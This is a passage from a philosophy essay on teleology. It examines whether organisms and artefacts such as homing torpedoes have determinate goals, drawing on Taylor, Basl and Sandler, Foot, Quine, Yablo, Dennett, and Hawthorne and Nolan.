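In "Where's the Good in Teleology?" (1992), Bedau combined value with an explanation like Wright's. In the strongest kind of case, a behaviour occurs because it leads to something good, and the goodness is part of the explanation. This rules out feeding the soil as a goal, but Wright's "because" already did so without relying on value. It is also hard to see how goodness could be part of the explanation when natural selection can spread a behaviour that is bad for the animal, such as the male antechinus's fatal mating.

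### Teleological centres of life

Environmental ethicists often do the reverse and derive an organism's good from its goals. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists) called each organism a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life" that pursues its own good in its own way. He wanted to show that people owe moral consideration to every living thing, including those that feel nothing. He therefore needed some things to be good or bad for a tree whether or not anyone cares about it, and he thought this was possible because the tree is directed at goals.

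Gene Spitler had criticized an earlier statement of this outlook, arguing that it was a factual error to say that organisms pursue their own good. Taylor (1983) replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* that the outlook was reasonable. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "pursue". A tree can have an interest in getting water without taking an interest in water, which would require a mind.

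According to Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Taylor and several other philosophers reason that because organisms are goal-directed, whatever helps an organism reach its goals is good for it and whatever hinders it is bad for it. If there is no fact about which outcome is the goal, there will sometimes be no fact about what is good for the organism either.

Despite this indeterminacy, watering a plant in a drought is good for it whether its goal is to grow leaves, to set seed or eventually to enrich the soil, because water helps it do all three. Whether cutting off its dead flowers is good for it depends on the goal. Farmers grow mustard as "green manure" and dig it into the ground before it sets seed. If the mustard's goal were to enrich the soil, digging it in would be good for it. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but rejecting the goal for that reason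 means using the plant's good to choose its goal, which reverses Taylor's order of explanation.

Gary Varner's *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) starts instead with an organism's parts. On his view, an organism has an interest in whatever its organs and other subsystems need to do what was adaptive for its ancestors. Sailors with scurvy, for example, had an interest in vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. This approach doesn't require one goal for the whole organism, but the functions of the parts can conflict. Robertson's castrated kokanee lost organs whose function was to help them breed, and their other organs then kept working for years longer than usual. Varner's account explains why castration was bad for them in one way and good in another, but it doesn't determine whether castration was good for them overall.

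### How the circle arises

Suppose we accept that a plant's goal must be good for it, as Bedau says, and that whatever promotes its goal is good for it, as Taylor says. If a botanist claims that the plant's goal is to set seed, then setting seed promotes that goal, because every outcome promotes itself. Setting seed is therefore good for the plant and meets Bedau's condition. The same argument works for a botanist who claims that the goal is to enrich the soil, and for any other proposed goal.

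Bedau anticipated the worry about circularity. He pointed out that it arises only for people who combine his account with one that bases value on goals or functions, and that even then the details might prevent it. He thought a circular combination could still teach us something, because we can grasp the idea of a purpose without noticing its connection with value. This is a fair defence of a theory about how two concepts are related. But it doesn't help anyone choose between seeds and soil, because knowing how purpose and value are related doesn't by itself identify either one.

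To choose an organism's goal, we need to identify either its good or its goal without relying on the other. In animals that can suffer, pain may be bad whatever their goals are. But plants presumably feel nothing, and an animal's pain doesn't show that its goal is to reproduce.

### What is good for a torpedo

In *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler avoid the circle by using selection history to identify an organism's goals. They argue that natural selection favoured the organism's parts and processes for certain effects, that this history makes the organism goal-directed, and that a goal-directed thing has a good of its own. Only the last claim mentions the good, so the goals don't depend on it.

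Basl and Sandler also try to say which part of the history counts. Flowers make nectar because it attracted pollinators to their ancestors. Suppose a new predator arrives that eats nectar and kills every flower without it. The surviving flowers are there because they fed the predator, but they have nectar because of the pollinators, so Basl and Sandler say that the nectar's goal is to attract pollinators. If the predator stayed for many generations, though, the plants would come to have nectar partly because it fed the predator, and the nectar would have two goals.

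The history of selection usually supplies several goals anyway. In a later book, which Moosavi discusses, Basl says that something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes one of the organism's ends. On this view, cutting off a sweet pea's dead flowers can be both good and bad for it. Basl counts only ends that selection favoured at the level of individual organisms. That would exclude the success of the X chromosome that destroys a male fly's other sperm, but not spawning, even though spawning kills the salmon.

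Basl and Sandler accept that the swamp plant, a flower formed by pure chance, would have no good of its own, so hail would not be bad for it. They admit that it seems odd for two identical flowers to differ in this way, but they think it would be worse to have no explanation of why acid rain is bad for an ordinary maple.

Moosavi objects that their third step doesn't follow. An effect that helped spread a trait in the past may not be good for the organism that has the trait now, or for anyone else. She cites Bedau's argument that clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, although nobody thinks they benefit from it. Basl and Sandler could insist that the crystals have a good too, but they would then give up the ordinary idea of a benefit, which was supposed to distinguish a maple from a stone.

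Engineers also select parts for their effects, so the same argument gives machines a good of their own. Basl and Sandler accept this, and suggest that even if humans died out, soaking in water would still be bad for our iron pans and rusting would still be bad for our cars. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl calls the view that organisms have interests and artefacts don't a "central dogma of environmental ethics".

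A homing torpedo would therefore have a good of its own. A net that stopped it would be bad for it, and hitting the destroyer would be good for it, even though the hit would blow it to pieces. This is less absurd than it sounds if spawning is good for a salmon that dies afterward. Whether sinking the destroyer would also be good for the torpedo depends on whether the engineers chose its parts for hitting ships or for sinking them. So the torpedo's good is as unclear as its goal was when we looked at people's intentions.

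One objection is that the torpedo's goals belong to the navy. Basl and Sandler reply with cases like that of the gunner who adopts his captain's goal. If parents use genetics and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician, the child still has that goal. Similarly, people bred blueberry bushes for tasty fruit, but alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes, which grow slowly in it and catch more diseases. These examples show that an outside origin doesn't prevent something from having a good, but a child and a bush plausibly have one for other reasons. Basl and Sandler also say that having a good doesn't by itself oblige anybody to take it into account, so their view doesn't imply that sailors have duties to torpedoes.

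Moosavi thinks artefacts depend on people in a different way. A car carries passengers, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying passengers is its function, because that is what people want cars for. A Merino sheep's wool serves the people who bred the sheep, but the sheep's heart would still serve the sheep if those people disappeared.

On her view, saying that something has a function assumes that someone or something benefits, and when the thing is part of an organism, the beneficiary is often the organism itself. She grants that this makes the argument look circular, but replies that there are independent reasons to accept a value-based account of functions. Those reasons may persuade someone who doubts that sheep can benefit from anything, but they don't settle whether a sheep benefits more from a long life or from many lambs.

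### Foot and Thompson on natural goodness

Philippa Foot, who told the story of the cave explorers, thought we judge living things by the standards of their own kind. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she built on Michael Thompson's work on sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". Most mayflies die before they can breed, but the sentence is still true because it describes how mayflies live rather than how often something happens. An individual that doesn't fit such a description may be defective.

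For Foot, a description of a form of life sets a standard only if it is about a feature that contributes, directly or indirectly, to self-maintenance or reproduction in that form of life. An owl that can't see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head isn't defective if the patch plays no part in the bird's life.

Foot's view deals well with the salmon. A salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies is a good example of its kind, and one that stays at sea until it dies of old age is not. Reproduction can be a goal even when it kills the parent, because the standard isn't what would be best for that individual. Feeding the trees isn't a goal, because it doesn't maintain the salmon or produce young.

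One can object that Foot simply assumes self-maintenance and reproduction are the right ends. Dying after spawning is as characteristic of Pacific salmon as spawning is, but her list of ends includes reproduction and not death. William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that evolution organises living things to spread their genes, not to flourish. Male elephant seals, for example, are huge and fight over females, sometimes crushing pups. Foot said she was using "function" in an everyday sense rather than in that of evolutionary biology. This explains why she didn't take her list from evolution, but it doesn't support the list.

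Thompson offers a better reply. When a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but when a person's skin cell divides, the person grows or heals. We can't tell which is happening by watching the dividing cell alone, because it depends on the cell's place in the life of that kind of organism. So when we describe something as eating, healing or breeding, we already rely on the idea that maintenance and reproduction are its ends, rather than deciding this after observing it neutrally.

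This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we could describe life without such ideas. It is less clear that the reply makes maintenance and reproduction ends, rather than just things organisms typically do. Death, too, has to be understood by its place in a life. A leaf may die because a fungus has infected it or because an annual plant is moving nitrogen into its seeds, and we have to know about the plant's life to tell which. If depending on context in this way were enough to make something an end, death would sometimes be one. Foot could answer that the leaf's death serves the seeds, but then she is using her list to interpret the life rather than finding the list in it.

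### Norms from self-maintenance

A list with only one item would be easier to defend, and the organisational accounts of function need only one, self-maintenance. On these accounts, a heart that stops pumping fails to do something the whole body needs. The same reasoning can set how fast the heart should pump, since the other organs need blood at a certain rate.

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend this idea to behaviour. Each repetition of a habit makes the next one easier. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But when many habits depend on one another, each can help or harm the whole network, and behaviour can be judged by that effect.

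They require three things of goal-directed behaviour. It has to begin in a way that marks it as an action towards the goal. It has to adjust to disturbances or switch to another strategy along the way. And it has to end suitably, for example by registering success and moving on, or by giving up coherently. A torpedo adjusts along the way, but it doesn't register a hit and move on, because the hit destroys it.

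Barandiaran and Rama illustrate their account with a mistake that Jean Piaget studied in infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and the infant finds it there. The adult then hides the toy in another place, B, while the infant watches, but the infant still reaches for A. On their account, this mistake is a breakdown in coordination among the infant's goals and habits.

An observer might detect a breakdown like this without knowing anything about evolution. But a lack of coordination shows only that two things conflict, not which is wrong. We blame the habit of reaching for A because we assume the infant wants the toy. If the infant's goal were to repeat a familiar movement, the reach would be correct.

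Some things that maintain themselves are bad for the person who has them. Moosavi reports Garson's example of panic disorder. After a panic attack, a person watches her body for signs of another, and her worry about them helps to bring one on. She avoids the place where the attack happened, so she never learns that the place was harmless. These processes help to keep the disorder going, but no doctor would say that this is what they are for. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that the disorder damages her wider network of habits. That is plausible, but we then have to explain why the wider network sets the standard rather than the disorder.

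Self-maintenance also seems to leave out too much. In a human embryo, cells between the developing fingers die, which lets the fingers separate. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that a leading organisational account can't assign a function to the traits that bring about this kind of programmed death. She also argues that Peter McLaughlin's version of the approach rests on the value judgement that persistence is the only good. If she is right about McLaughlin, his account doesn't avoid the question of what is good for an organism, because it depends on a particular answer.

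Holt proposes that a trait can also have a function by helping a larger system it belongs to, or other systems of the same type. The embryo's cells would then die for the sake of the hand, and a salmon would spawn for the sake of young salmon. Feeding the trees would still not count as a function, but an annual plant's nutrients might serve one when they fed seedlings of its own species. Adding reproduction also brings back the choice between two ends, which self-maintenance alone had avoided.

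### Can we recognise a mistake first?

We could also look for mistakes and work out the goal from them, instead of starting with the good. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed activities are the kind that can go well or badly. Blood, for example, has to clot when a vessel is injured and only then, and the clot has to be neither too small nor too large.

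Platelets, the tiny cells that start a clot, detect an injury indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. Feeding also depends on markers. A mammal stops eating partly because its stomach stretches. Nutrients commonly take several hours to reach its tissues, and it would badly overeat if it waited for them.

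Relying on a marker can lead to mistakes. A fatty deposit in an artery can carry the same amino acids, and the platelets may then form a clot that blocks the artery even though there is no injury. This is a mistake only if the platelets' goal is to prevent dangerous bleeding, because they succeeded if their goal is to stick to those amino acids. Whether a T-5 that reached a noisemaker failed also depends on what its goal was.

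Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy used a similar case against Nagel in 1984. In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel seemed committed to saying that the immune system's goal was to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the immune system has misidentified its target because some of the body's cells carry markers it can't distinguish from those of an infection. This description of the disease is sensible, but it relies on knowing the immune system's goal.

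They start from goals on which they expect agreement, such as getting food, avoiding predators, fighting infections and reproducing, and don't claim to discover such goals from mistakes alone. They say they know of no argument against these goals. They also acknowledge that self-sacrifice doesn't serve the animal's own survival. Their starting list is close to Foot's, so someone who questioned hers could also question theirs.

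An organism's own corrections might be better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's list. Some harmful bacteria smell like food to the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which approaches them and risks infection. Worms can learn from this experience to avoid the smell, which suggests that the first approach was a mistake by some standard in the worm, not just by the biologist's. Young zebra finches practise their songs thousands of times, and brain cells that signal reward become more active when a song comes closer to their father's. A researcher could use this activity to identify a poor attempt without first deciding what the song is for.

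Still, the evidence from the finch shows only that it is trying to match a song, not whether its further goal is to attract a mate or to hold a territory. An organism's corrections can also be wrong. If a rat eats a new food and then falls ill for an unrelated reason, it may avoid that food afterwards, even though eating it was not a mistake.

We can sometimes recognise a mistake before we have chosen a single goal, but only if it would be a mistake under every plausible goal. A clot that blocks an artery to the heart can stop an animal from feeding, surviving and breeding, so it is a mistake whichever of these is the goal. But when a male antechinus mates until he dies, his behaviour is a mistake if his goal is to survive and a success if his goal is to leave offspring.

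## Whether a system can have a goal that is only partly specified

After all these tests, the male antechinus still has two plausible goals and the torpedo has several. We can't correctly call any single outcome the goal of either, but a system might be directed at something without being directed at one exactly described outcome. Similarly, a man who borrows ten pounds from a friend owes her ten pounds, even though there is no particular banknote that he owes.

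### Relief from slooplessness

Suppose a man wants a sloop, which is a kind of sailing boat. He may want a particular boat that he has seen in the harbour, or he may be happy with any sloop. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), W. V. Quine described someone who would take any sloop as seeking "mere relief from slooplessness". The two wants differ in the order of their parts:

- There is a sloop x such that the man wishes that he had x.
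- The man wishes that there were a sloop x that he had.

Quine called wanting a particular sloop relational and wanting any sloop notional. Ernest's hunting of lions in Africa is probably notional, but it would be relational if he were after one lion that had escaped from a circus.

A man with a notional want for a sloop wants a sloop, but no particular one. His goal is coarse but determinate, because any sloop would satisfy him and questioning him would not reveal a missing detail.

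We can often tell whether someone wants a particular object or any object of that kind by taking the object away. If somebody else buys the boat, a man who wanted that boat may try to buy it back, while a man who wanted any sloop will look for another. Similarly, if the destroyer slips away and another ship with the same sound takes its place, the torpedo follows the new ship, so its steering was never directed at that destroyer in particular, even if the captain's plan was.

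Knowing which object someone's goal is about may not settle how finely the goal is specified. Quine imagines that Ralph suspects a man in a brown hat of being a spy. Ralph doesn't realise that this man, Ortcutt, is also the man he once saw at the beach and considers a pillar of the community. Similarly, a captain may want to sink the ship ahead and not want to sink the ship carrying his brother, without knowing that they are the same ship. A simple torpedo can't be in this position, because it doesn't have two ways of thinking about one ship.

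Notional wants can also be vague. The man who wants any sloop may never have considered whether one with a rotten hull would do. Quine admitted that the line between people who strive for something and people who don't quite strive for it is "a vague and obscure affair". He also defended using an English sentence to describe what a mouse fears, comparing this to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. His defence is fair as long as we remember that the sentence may contain details that make no difference to the mouse.

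### Bands and directions

A goal can also be a range of states. The governor that let an engine settle at 98 or 102 turns a minute seemed to be directed at a range of speeds around 100. The obvious objection is that a range needs limits, and choosing between 98–102 and 97–103 is no easier than choosing one exact speed.

Some systems do have edges of their own. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it warms to 21. Between those temperatures, it switches nothing. If the goal has to do with the room's temperature, it is reasonable to say that the goal is the band from 19 to 21, and that it is a mistake to ask whether it is really 20 or 20.3. The governor responds a little to every departure from 100 turns a minute, and how far the speed strays depends on the load, so the edges of its band are less definite. But the band still clearly excludes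 50 turns a minute, just as red clearly excludes green even though it has no sharp boundary with orange.

A goal may not even need a band. The philosopher Pruss considers the sharpness of human eyesight on a scale from 20/0, which no human has, to 20/∞, total blindness. He points out that we could say eyes do better or worse by degrees, with no level that counts as success, instead of saying that they have a target level and that an eye that misses it is abnormal. He still counts some things about humans as abnormal, such as immoral actions, but he thinks the distinction between normal and abnormal may apply less often than defenders of teleology suppose.

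A bacterium moving towards food seems to have a goal that is only partly specified. McShea and Babcock describe how the water and the bacterium's own imperfect steering keep knocking it off course, but it still moves on average towards a higher concentration of food. No particular concentration has to count as reaching the goal. We can express this with the contrastive claim that the bacterium is directed up the gradient rather than down it.

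To test a contrastive claim, we need a situation where one outcome can occur without the other. A system is directed at A rather than B if its corrections favour A in such situations. An ordinary torpedo is directed towards the noise rather than away from it, and crossing its wires reverses this. But neither torpedo is directed at sinking a ship rather than damaging it, because better pumps might keep the ship afloat but wouldn't change how the torpedo steers. We can't make this comparison between the explosion and its pressure wave, because neither can occur without the other.

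A claim that a system is directed at one thing rather than another can be true of the torpedo even if nobody can say what its goal is. But a marble is directed at the bottom of a bowl rather than the rim in the same sense. Putting goal claims in this contrastive form makes them easier to test, but we still need some other reason to say that torpedoes have goals and marbles don't.

### Three candidates for the torpedo

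People who think that the torpedo must have a goal of the ordinary, non-contrastive kind can use supervaluation, a method that philosophers developed for vague words. On this method, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it exact, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither true nor false. Suppose it is acceptable to draw the line for a tall man anywhere between 180 and 188 centimetres. Then it is true that a man of 195 centimetres is tall and false that a man of 160 is. It is neither true nor false that a man of 184 is tall, because he is tall on some choices of the line and not on others.

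Suppose there are three acceptable choices for the torpedo's goal: to hit a ship, to explode against it, or to sink it. The table shows whether the torpedo has reached its goal after each of four runs.

| What happens | Goal is to hit | Goal is to explode against the ship | Goal is to sink | "It reached its goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misses | No | No | No | False |
| It hits but doesn't explode | Yes | No | No | Neither |
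| It explodes but the ship stays afloat | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| It sinks the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |

"The torpedo has a goal" is true because the torpedo has one whichever of the three choices we make. "Its goal is to feed the fish" is false, and "its goal is to sink a ship" is neither true nor false. We can therefore say that the torpedo has a goal without saying that any one choice is correct.

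On this view, oddly, it is true that one of the three outcomes is the torpedo's goal, but not true of any particular outcome that it is the goal. Supporters of supervaluation accept similar results elsewhere. They say that a man of 184 centimetres is either tall or not tall, although neither "he is tall" nor "he is not tall" is true. Anyone who rejects that result will also reject the one about the torpedo.

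The method also depends on which choices we allow. If reaching the loudest noise is acceptable too, then "its goal has to do with a ship" changes from true to neither true nor false. More seriously, every column of the table begins by giving the torpedo a goal, so "it has a goal" could hardly have come out false. We could do the same for the marble, whose goal might be the lowest point of the bowl, the state of least energy or being at rest. Supervaluation is a good answer to the argument that the torpedo can't have a goal because no single candidate is correct, but it gives no reason to reject the view that all such goals are projections.

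### The pigeon that pecks at red

These ways of keeping the goal coarse would be more useful with a rule for how coarse it should be. Stephen Yablo's work on causes suggests one. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet target and pecks. *Proportionality* (2021) reports Yablo's view that it is at least better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did. He also makes the stronger claim that, in this case, the statement about scarlet is false. "Scarlet" is too specific because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. "Coloured" would be too general because she would have ignored a green target.

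By analogy, we should describe a goal using the details that make a difference to the system's corrections, and leave out the details that don't. For the torpedo, we can begin with the description "that destroyer" and change one thing at a time:

- Another destroyer with the same sound produces the same turns, so it needn't be that one.
- A merchant ship with the same sound also produces the same turns, so it needn't be a destroyer.
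- A noisemaker can produce them too, so it needn't be a ship.
- A ship drifting with its engines off doesn't attract the torpedo, so there has to be a noise.

This leaves something like "the loudest noise of the kind its hydrophones can pick up".

Suppose that after hail a plant grows new leaves until it has about its usual leaf area, no matter which branches carry them. "About its usual leaf area" then describes the goal of the regrowth at the right level of detail. The exact shape the plant would have had without the hail is too specific, because the regrowth stops without restoring that shape. "Some living plant or other" is too general, because a plant with a tenth of its leaves is alive and keeps growing more.

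The rule is much less help in deciding how far along the causal chain the goal lies. Red and scarlet are a more general and a more specific description of one target, but hitting a ship and sinking it are two events. We can use the rule to find a coarser description of either "hitting that destroyer" or "sinking that destroyer", but not to choose between them. We could extend it by asking which later events make a difference to the torpedo's steering, but that would take us back past the hit and the noise to the current in the rudder motor, as examining the mechanism did.

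Even for grain, someone has to decide which differences in behaviour matter. Sophie might peck very slightly harder at scarlet than at crimson. No two destroyers sound exactly alike, so the torpedo's rudder will move a little differently for each. If every such difference counts, the rule leads to an absurdly detailed goal. For a torpedo, it makes sense to count only differences in where it ends up. That suits a captain whose ship might be hit, but it doesn't follow from the rule. So we can use the rule to find out whether there is one correct grain only after we have chosen the grain at which to describe behaviour.

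The rule also makes it hard for a system to be mistaken. A torpedo steers towards a decoy just as it would towards a real target, so we have to define its goal broadly enough that hitting the decoy counts as a success. Likewise, Dretske's bacteria would succeed when they followed a bar magnet to their deaths. To call either case a failure, we have to rely on something besides the system's responses, such as what somebody wanted or what natural selection favoured.

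### The coin machine in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks even those facts won't always be enough. He imagines an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters and rejects other coins. The device sometimes accepts a worthless metal disc. We call this a mistake because the device's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. If nobody's purposes counted, we could just as well call the device a detector of quarters or discs, and then it would have made no mistake.

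According to Dennett, a standard machine can't distinguish a United States quarter from a Panamanian quarter-balboa made between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same metal stock. If somebody ships the machine to Panama, a quarter-balboa puts it into the same physical state that an American quarter did before. But accepting the quarter-balboa is now correct, and accepting an American quarter is an error.

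The first coin is a less clear case. Dennett thinks that if the Panamanian drinks company chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, it detects one correctly on its first day. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing until someone decides to use it. Giving the device a memory wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose it has a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left America and that nobody has reset. When the next coin raises the count, we still can't tell whether the machine has misidentified a quarter or correctly identified a quarter-balboa.

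Something similar happened to the captured T-5s. Their steering hadn't changed, but the Germans had wanted them to reach ships, while the Americans who fired them in tests wanted to find out whether they would head for a noisemaker.

Most philosophers would accept all this about a drinks machine. Jerry Fodor and John Searle, among others, think that people are different, because what a person means or wants doesn't depend on anybody else's purposes. Dennett disagrees. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, perhaps including some its builder would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are still borrowed from its builder, then ours are borrowed too, since natural selection built our bodies as machines for preserving genes.

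Dennett concludes that when two interpretations of an organ's function or a thought's content fit equally well, there is no fact about which is correct, because natural selection has no written specification that could settle the matter. His example is the wiring in many animals' visual systems that responds to left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that the wiring is useful because, in nature, a strongly symmetrical shape is usually another animal facing you. The wiring could be a detector of predators, or of predators, rivals and mates. Dennett doesn't think there is a principled answer beyond what we can work out from how the wiring normally helps.

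Dennett can still hold that some interpretations are better than others. He says that natural selection favoured hearts for circulating blood and not for their rhythm, so he could also deny that plants grow in order to feed the soil. His view is stronger than the claim that some goals are coarse, because he thinks that even after a thorough study of a person, there can be two accounts of what she means and no fact that makes either one correct.

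Dennett's argument from the robot is weaker than his description of the drinks machine. Even if our goals come from natural selection, they can be more definite than what selection favoured. An admiral may tell a captain only to stop a ship, and the captain may then decide to do it by damaging the engines. Natural selection never favoured one-masted sloops over two-masted ketches, but a person can want a sloop and not a ketch. Dennett could reply that we know this only because she says so, looks at sloops and walks past ketches, and that when everything she says and does fits two interpretations equally well, there is nothing more to know. Instead of the robot, this reply relies on the claim that there are no facts about what people want beyond the ones that support an interpretation, which is exactly what Fodor and Searle reject.

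Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is more sympathetic. Quine had argued that more than one account of what people mean can fit all the facts. Bennett says that this thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett makes unnecessary opponents by tying himself to it. If Bennett is right, we can accept Dennett's treatment of the coin machine without deciding whether human thoughts are indeterminate.

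### Where a falling rock is going

Tugby regards goals as genuine features of the world that can't be reduced to anything else, but a goal could be real in this sense and still be only partly specified. A real power to break windows, for example, need not be a power to break any particular window. The question is whether an outcome has to be exact before it can direct anything.

John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan's 2006 account of teleological causation gives some support to partly specified goals. They describe what the world would be like if ends really did direct things, as in the old idea that a rock falls because it seeks the centre of the Earth. Kodaj explains that they first reject the idea that a future end causes what leads to it. A foetus that dies in an accident never reaches its end, and an event that never happens can't cause anything. So on their account the end doesn't have to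 be an actual event. It can then lack some details, because a sinking that never happens has no exact time and leaves no wreck at any exact depth.

In Kodaj's presentation of Hawthorne and Nolan's model, the rock is disposed to follow, at every moment, the path that will bring it towards its end fastest for at least a short time afterwards. Hawthorne and Nolan don't require it to take the quickest route overall, because real rocks don't always do so. If there is a bucket under the rock, the quickest route to the centre of the Earth goes round the bucket, but a real rock falls into it.

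This requires some way to measure how fast the rock is approaching its end, but the end doesn't have to be a point. Suppose it is a ball of radius r around the Earth's centre. A rock at distance d from the centre is d − r from the ball. Since r doesn't change, the rock approaches the ball as fast as it approaches the centre, and the same path is best for both. While the rock is outside the ball, its fall also fits any smaller ball around the centre. Hawthorne and Nolan's model therefore allows a range of places to be an end, but we can't tell from the rock's path how large that range is.

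We also can't use the model to decide whether the torpedo's goal is the hit or the explosion, since both happen at the ship. To apply the model to a sinking, we would first have to say what counts as being closer to one, since a sinking isn't a place that anything can move towards.

Kodaj thinks the model fails as an account of goal-directedness. He imagines a Moon Stone that jumps towards the Moon every five seconds and falls towards the centre of the Earth between jumps. Each jump covers 99.9% of the remaining distance, or all of it once the stone is within a kilometre, so a stone starting from the Earth would arrive at about the third jump. Between jumps it meets Hawthorne and Nolan's condition for seeking the centre of the Earth, but its goal, if it has one, is obviously the Moon.

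The Moon Stone breaks the laws of physics, as a reviewer complained to Kodaj, but a better-guided torpedo raises a related problem. Suppose a torpedo runs at 25 knots and a ship one nautical mile away crosses in front of it at 15 knots. If the torpedo always points at the ship, it first closes the distance at 25 knots, but it gradually falls in behind the ship and takes 3 minutes 45 seconds to reach it. If it aims ahead of the ship, it closes the distance at only 20 knots but arrives in 3 minutes. Yet only the torpedo that always points at the ship meets the condition for seeking it.

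Hawthorne and Nolan could answer that the better torpedo's end is the place where it will meet the ship, since it heads straight there. But if the ship turns, that place moves and the torpedo changes course to follow it. A natural explanation is that the ship was the torpedo's end all along. So the model allows a coarse end, but we may have to decide what the end is before we can tell whether the torpedo fits the model.

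### Goals that almost everything has

If goals can be very coarse, almost everything may seem to have one. A torpedo launched in mid-Atlantic could have the goal of being somewhere in the Atlantic, and a stone could have the goal of being somewhere. Some accounts of powers come close to this view. *Teleological Dispositions* starts from the intuition that a disposition somehow points towards what would happen if it were manifested. A fragile vase would then be directed at breaking, even if it never breaks.

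Kodaj objects to the related idea that every causal power is directed at a goal. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, but it doesn't strive to repel them, and there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. One can call this repulsion goal-directed, but he thinks the phrase would then no longer refer to what people found puzzling about acorns and foetuses.

We can exclude the coarsest goals without settling that dispute. The torpedo would end up somewhere in the Atlantic without any corrections, so its corrections aren't directed at that outcome in any useful sense. The same is true of any goal once we make it coarse enough that the system would reach it anyway.

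Many things make no relevant corrections. McShea and Babcock point out that a thrown ball doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind. An old mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, whereas a modern watch that takes the time from a phone corrects itself. Making the goal coarser wouldn't make the old watch correct itself. The marble in the bowl does return to the bottom, but it would be a problem even if we required exact goals, because the lowest point of a bowl is as exact as any goal.

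### Questions that need a finer answer

A coarse description of a goal may also explain too little. If we say only that the T-5 was directed at "a ship", we can't explain why it so often struck near the stern. To explain that, we need to say it was directed at the noise of the propellers. So we shouldn't stop at the first coarse description that seems true. This example supports the rule based on Yablo's pigeon, because the finer description explains more by identifying something that affected the torpedo's course: moving the propellers to another part of the ship would have changed it. If the difference between two descriptions would never affect the torpedo, choosing between them can't help explain its course.

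Moral judgements are harder because two people can behave identically and still deserve different judgements, like the two drivers, only one of whom meant to kill the man in the road. Someone judging a captain for the deaths of a ship's crew may want to know whether he meant them to drown, and knowing only that he had some goal involving the ship won't help.

The captain's plans will often settle whether he intended the drownings. If he ordered his men to fire on the lifeboats, his goal was specific enough to include them. But people also form intentions without settling every detail, and the problem of closeness suggests that there may sometimes be no fact about whether a particular death was part of the plan. In such a case we can still blame the captain, because he expected sailors to drown and fired anyway, perhaps when he could have waited until the ship was closer to rescue.

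That is enough for someone who thinks blame depends on what people knowingly cause. A supporter of double effect also needs to know whether the captain intended the deaths or merely foresaw them. If there is no fact about which he did, the supporter has to either accept that there may be no fact about whether the attack was permissible or judge it by something other than the captain's intention.
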